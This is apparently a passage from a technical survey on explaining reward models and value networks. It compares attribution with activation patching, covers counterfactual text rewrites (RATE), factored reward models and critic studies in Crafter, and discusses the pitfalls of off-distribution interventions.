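$$\Delta = P(\text{tool} \mid \text{question with cue}) - P(\text{tool} \mid \text{question alone}).$$

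If the question doesn't require the tool, a positive difference means the model has learned a shortcut. This also measures behaviour, but it could be used to grade attributions, which should give the cue more credit when the difference is larger.

Planted cues can make an attribution method look better than it is. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attributions often follow whatever stands out visually, whether or not it is informative. In Atari games the important objects contrast sharply with a plain background, so a method that only marked conspicuous things would appear to work. Researchers can control for this by training two agents with the same symbol on the screen, where the symbol is informative for one agent and changes at random for the other. A faithful method should mark the symbol only for the first agent. De Haan and colleagues' control tasks already have this form, because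 their comparison network received random noise in place of the previous action.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, want to check explanations against a fully known mechanism. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that gradients can pass from the joystick and the memory to the pixels. Their two versions match the reference emulator exactly, in memory and on screen, on all 64 supported games. An attribution method applied to the console can therefore be proved wrong. So far they have demonstrated this only on the path from the joystick to the screen. The known mechanism is also the game's, not that of an agent's network, so it can reveal what causes reward, but researchers still have to find out separately what the network uses.

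### Reliance or unfamiliarity

A network may respond erratically to an altered state it has never encountered, so a changed output could reflect unfamiliarity rather than reliance on the altered feature. Atrey and colleagues raise this objection to saliency maps, because blurring or covering part of the screen produces images that never appear in the game. Editing the game's state avoids such images but can still produce situations that never arise in play, such as a score that counts down.

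If the lamp matched the charge on every round of training, any test that separates them has to use a combination the network has not been trained on. The tester therefore has to judge whether the network's response suggests that it relies on one of them or that the unfamiliar combination disrupted its estimate.

HackAtari makes the games easier. Blüml and colleagues argue that failing at a harder game might only show poor adaptation, whereas failing at one that people find no harder reveals a flaw in what the agent learned. An easier game rules out difficulty as the cause of failure, but not unfamiliarity. For example, stationary cars make Freeway trivial for a person, but the network wasn't trained on them. Likewise, an agent that fails when shields move by one pixel is fragile, but the failure doesn't identify a misleading feature it relied on.

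Gajcin and Dusparic compare the agent with policies that don't receive the suspect feature as input. If one of these policies succeeds in the altered state, the task is still possible there. But this comparison generally still can't show whether the agent failed because it relies on the feature or because the altered state was unfamiliar, since the change adds nothing unfamiliar to the input of a policy that doesn't receive the feature. Their Taxi test avoids this problem because the tested policy had trained with scrambled destinations. Mismatches between destination and description were already familiar to it, so its failure must have come from relying on the description.

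How an agent fails is stronger evidence. A confused agent could do anything, but one that relies on a known feature should make a particular mistake. When the coin moved, the CoinRun agents ran competently to the place where it used to be. For a value estimate, the test can be numerical. If the robot's estimate is charge plus lamp reading, then whatever the charge, making the lamp one unit brighter should raise the estimate by 1 and making it two units brighter should raise it by 2, a pattern that confusion is unlikely to produce.

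The score in Pong with a hidden opponent is weaker evidence in this respect, because one would also expect a confused agent to play at random level. Delfosse and colleagues therefore tried a second variation, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball. The agents did worse there too, although every object was still on the screen. The movements of the agent's paddle would be better evidence than its score, because a paddle that lines up with the motionless opponent while the ball goes elsewhere is following the opponent.

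## Interventions inside reward and value networks

Changing a game or a robot's lamp can show which inputs a value estimate depends on, but not how the network computes the estimate from them. Researchers can study that computation by overwriting the network's intermediate results while it runs. They don't have to infer the causal graph from data, because the graph is the network's own computation. Attributions and interventions can still disagree about which steps matter.

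In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared causal and correlational explanations in reward models for language models. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a value network predicts reward that is still to come. For example, the value of a half-written proof is the average score of the complete proofs the language model would go on to write from it. Training often uses both, with the value network, or critic, predicting the reward model's score from the unfinished text. Findings about reward models may not hold for value networks, but both reduce a large internal state to one number.

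### Splitting the score over layers

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. Every layer adds to these vectors twice. Its attention block brings in information from other tokens, and its MLP block (a small network) processes each token separately. A reward model takes the final vector $h$ at the last token and computes

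$$r = w \cdot h + b,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Since $h$ is the token's initial vector $e$ plus everything the layers added, the score splits in the same way:

$$r = w \cdot e + \sum_{\ell} \big(w \cdot \text{attn}_\ell + w \cdot \text{mlp}_\ell\big) + b.$$

Each term is one component's attribution. The network divides $h$ by its overall size just before the last step, so the split is exact only if we hold that size fixed.

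Activation patching measures a component's effect by experiment. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the standard procedure:

1. Run the network on one input and store its activations, which are the intermediate results.
2. Run it on a second input and record the output.
3. Run the second input again, but overwrite the chosen component's activation with the stored one, and let the later layers recompute.
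4. Compare the outputs of steps 2 and 3.

Suppose a small reward model has three components. The first writes 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, in a direction orthogonal to $w$. The second reads this number and adds three times its value to the score. The third adds 5 to every response's score. A good response therefore scores 8 and a bad one 5.

| Component | Attribution for the good response | Change after patching from the bad response |
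|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −3 |
| Second | 3 | −3 |
| Third | 5 | 0 |

The attribution measures a component's direct contribution, while patching measures its total effect, including the effect through later components. The first component therefore has no attribution but a large effect, and the opposite is true of the third.

Patching can also miss a component when another can compensate for it. If the second component contributes 3 points and a fourth makes up any shortfall, patching the second alone does not change the value estimate. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) cites a result by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that ranking components one at a time can miss those whose importance depends on others.

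### Attribution and patching in two reward models

Nadaf studied two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with about 8 billion parameters and 64 blocks (one attention block and one MLP block in each of 32 layers). The last layers had the largest attributions. For each model and each quality (helpfulness, correctness and safety), the final MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 response pairs.

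For patching, Nadaf took the response people preferred and replaced one block's activations with those from the rejected response. The rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and patching effects would be 1 if both methods ranked the 64 blocks in the same order.

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
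| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

Four of the six correlations are negative, including the only three that are significant at the 5% level. (The paper's caption reports three negative correlations and two significant ones.) But each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, because patching all 64 blocks took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with ten seconds for attribution. The p-values treat the 64 blocks as the sample, so they don't measure how much the correlation would vary from pair to pair. The results show that attribution can be a poor guide to patching effects, but not that the two usually rank blocks in opposite orders.

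In the helpfulness pair for Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91). The first two MLPs had the largest patching effects (30.31 and 11.53), followed by the first attention block (6.09). In the correctness pair, attention blocks in the middle layers had the largest patching effects.

The attributions and patching results differ partly because the attributions cover only what a block adds at the last token, while patching replaces the block's output at every token. Later attention blocks can carry that change to the last token, so an early block can affect the score through many routes that its attribution omits. Nadaf adds that patching late MLPs had almost no effect because parallel paths compensate for them.

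Compensation can't explain the near-zero effect of swapping the last MLP's output, because no block comes after it. If that MLP had added 5.60 more to the preferred response than to the rejected one, the swap should have lowered the score by roughly that much. It may have added about the same to both, like the third component in the example. But across the helpfulness pairs, the gap between the two responses typically reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through Skywork's layers, so late layers usually do add to the gap. The near-zero effect may be specific to this pair, or it may result from how the software aligned two different texts token by token.

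*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports a similar gap in a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features out of thousands. Zeroing the feature ranked first by association barely changed the probability of the word "Turkish", while zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. A gradient closely predicted both changes, so a calculation that takes little compute can work if it estimates the effect of the intervention itself.

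### Rewriting the response

Patching locates an effect inside the network, but an engineer may first want to know which properties of a text raise its reward. Comparing the average rewards of long and short responses, for example, mixes the effect of length with that of writing quality if the long responses are also better written.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, instead estimate the average effect of changing only one attribute,

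$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(Y(1)) - R(Y(0))\big],$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the same response with and without the attribute. They ask a language model to rewrite each response. A rewrite usually changes other things too, so they have the model rewrite the rewrite back to the original attribute, and compare the two rewritten versions. If both contain the same unwanted changes, these cancel out.

In a 2024 test with a known answer, they added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel. The reward model should dislike the mistakes but not care about the first letter. Two of their reviews show how the estimates differ:

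| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel, has mistakes | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Begins with a consonant, no mistakes | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the originals gives an estimated effect of −2.4 points for a vowel. Comparing each original with its rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0, because the rewriter corrected the spelling without being asked. Comparing the rewritten versions gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05. In the full experiment, the first two estimates became more negative as the number of mistakes grew, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

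Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effect of everything else. The first assumption would fail, for example, if the rewriter corrected spelling only when lengthening a response.

On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Much of the "length bias" that people attribute to reward models may therefore come from the data used to measure it. One model was designed to correct several biases of another, including a preference for length, but it had improved less than the simple comparison suggested.

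The second rewrite also matters here. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen responses from the length experiment, with scores from ArmoRM. In these eight, greater length raises the reward by 0.019 on average if we compare originals with single rewrites, but by only 0.002 if we use double rewrites in place of the originals. Eight responses are far too few to estimate the effect, but they show how large the correction can be.

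The meaning of an effect measured by rewriting text depends on the rewriter's instructions. A longer answer usually contains more information, so "the effect of length" includes the effect of whatever the rewriter added. Some texts also lack the attribute being changed. For example, when the rewriter changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

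### Changing the final answer

Yang and colleagues edited text to test whether spurious information had leaked into the supposedly causal factors of their factored reward model, whose identifiability theorem appeared earlier. Swapping the spurious factors would be uninformative, because the model computes its score only from the factors meant to cause the reward.

They used solutions to maths problems that end with a boxed answer. In one test they replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one, and in the other they replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, leaving the rest of the solution unchanged. They made 100 edits of each kind for each of seven datasets.

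| Reward model | Share that fell, correct to wrong | Share that rose, wrong to correct | Average change, correct to wrong | Average change, wrong to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factored | 86.1% | 86.6% | −0.76 | +0.77 |
| GoalRM | 70.1% | 70.9% | −0.62 | +0.63 |
| Standard | 65.0% | 63.7% | −0.48 | +0.51 |
| InfoRM | 29.1% | 27.6% | −0.25 | +0.26 |

GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods also designed to keep irrelevant information out of the score. The size of a change depends partly on each model's reward scale, so the shares are better evidence than the averages. The shares show that the factored model responds more reliably to the final answer. But an edited solution contradicts itself, because its reasoning still leads to the old answer. A model could do well on this test by checking only the boxed answer.

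The evidence that the factored model ignores spurious features is mixed. To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred solutions by length and compared the average reward of each group. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.12 for a method designed specifically to remove length bias. This evidence is correlational because nobody changed the length of a solution. Longer solutions may belong to harder problems, for instance, and opposite effects of length and difficulty on reward could cancel out.

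Their test of flattering phrases did involve an intervention. They put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, so that the phrase predicted the human preference. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each group. On test data similar to the training data, the factored model's accuracy was 1.7 percentage points lower than when it was trained and tested without the phrase, while the standard model's was 11.4 points lower. The factored model had therefore learned to rely on the phrase much less, although this experiment doesn't show which of the model's internal factors carried information about it.

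### Studies of value networks

Patching experiments on value networks seem to be rare. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studied a trained critic by changing its inputs rather than its internal activations. The agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls.

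A player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 states from just before the agent collected its first diamond and made four versions of each: one with both the diamond and the pickaxe, one with only the diamond, one with only the pickaxe, and one with neither. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.61% of the states, compared with 25% expected from random ranking. In 82.25% of states in a similar test, the critic valued water more when the agent was thirsty and in poor health than when it was not.

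They conclude that the critic contains an implicit model of the world, arguing that if it had learned only correlations, a diamond would raise the estimate even without a pickaxe. But a network can also learn that a diamond and a pickaxe *together* tend to come just before a reward, which is still a correlation. The experiment does show that the critic combines the two inputs, which a separate score for each would not reveal.

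In another test, they swapped the agent's inventory between an early and a late moment of the same episode. In 89.1% of the episodes, the late inventory lowered the value estimate at both moments. The agent has no memory, so the critic apparently uses the inventory as a proxy for how many achievements are already complete. This shortcut works during normal play, but if somebody gave a new player the late inventory, the critic would lower its estimate even though all the points for making those tools were still available. Like the scoreboard in Gopher, the inventory is an effect of past rewards that the network uses to predict future ones.

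The low estimates are consistent with the agent ending 69% of its episodes by walking into lava. Dying this way loses no points, while staying alive risks losing health. The critic's estimate was negative in about 72% of cases just before the agent entered the lava. The level of the value matters here too, because ending the episode is worth zero. The behavior disappeared when Naderi and colleagues trained an agent with a 2-point penalty for dying.

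Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, intervened on internal activations, but in language models without a separate value network. They define the value of an unfinished answer as the probability that the model will finish it correctly. They trained a probe, a small network, to predict this value from the activations of one layer. The probe worked about as well with less than 1% of the activations as with all of them, and they call this small subset "value neurons".

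Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. Averaged over four layers, the model's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, compared with 74.6% when they zeroed random neurons. In a test on one layer, accuracy on two sets of factual questions changed by less than 4 percentage points. The neurons clearly matter for reasoning, but the experiment measured answers rather than a value estimate, so the model could need them for the calculations themselves. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the neurons may simply have unusually large activations.

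The probe's predictions also leave doubt about what these neurons represent. Before a model had written anything, the probe ranked a correctly answered question above a wrongly answered one 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking by question length alone gave 62%, and for the smallest model it did better than the probe. The neurons may partly represent how hard a question looks.

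Interventions on robot policies also don't show what causes a value estimate. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes scaling selected internal features up or down and observing how the robot behaves. To explain a value estimate this way, researchers would have to apply the same edits to a critic and record its output.

### Activations that no input can produce

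Patching can put a network in a state that it could never reach by itself. Altered games have a milder version of this problem, since their unfamiliar states can occur. Suppose the delivery robot's critic has one internal unit for charge and another for the lamp reading. Copying the lamp unit's activation from a run with a full battery into a run with 2 units of charge makes the two internal units indicate different charge levels, which never happened in training. But a brighter bulb would have the same effect, so the result predicts something that could happen.

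Now suppose instead that two units, $u_1$ and $u_2$, both copy the charge input, and that the critic computes

$$V = 2u_1 + 10(u_1 - u_2).$$

The units are always equal, so the estimate is always $2C$ and never exceeds 10. Patching only $u_1$ from a full-battery run into a run with a charge of 2 gives $2 \times 5 + 10 \times 3 = 40$. This result follows from the formula, but no charge level, bulb or broken sensor could make the critic output 40.

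The largest effect in the reward-lens experiment may be partly of this kind. Patching Skywork's first MLP changed the score by 30.31, although the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness pairs differed by only 6.4 on average. The first MLP mostly processes individual words. Replacing its output at every token combines the initial vectors of one response with processed versions of words from another, and probably no text would produce that combination. The patching results may therefore overstate the early layers' role in ordinary scoring.

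Nadaf's library includes a check for this problem. It measures how far a patched activation lies from those that ordinary responses produce, accounting for how activations normally vary together, and flags patches that lie far away. It then classes a flagged patch as harmless if its effect on the score is small and as pernicious if it is large. The check would have to cover the combined state that later layers receive, because in the critic above, a value of 5 for $u_1$ is normal on its own but impossible when $u_2$ is 2.

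*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) includes a control that repeats the whole procedure, including the selection of the most effective components, with random numbers in place of the stored activations. If the real activations restore the model's answer and the random ones don't, the effect isn't just a reaction to disturbance. This control doesn't rule out impossible combinations, because a real activation can still be incompatible with the rest of the network's state.

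Editing the input, as in Reber and colleagues' rewrites or the altered Crafter states, avoids combinations of activations that no actual input produces. However, an edited input changes many components at once, so it can establish that the pickaxe raises the critic's estimate but not which part of the network is responsible. Researchers can combine input editing with patching by taking activations from an edited input and patching larger groups of components together, so that fewer of them are inconsistent with each other. Patching both $u_1$ and $u_2$ gives 10, the critic's real estimate for a full battery.
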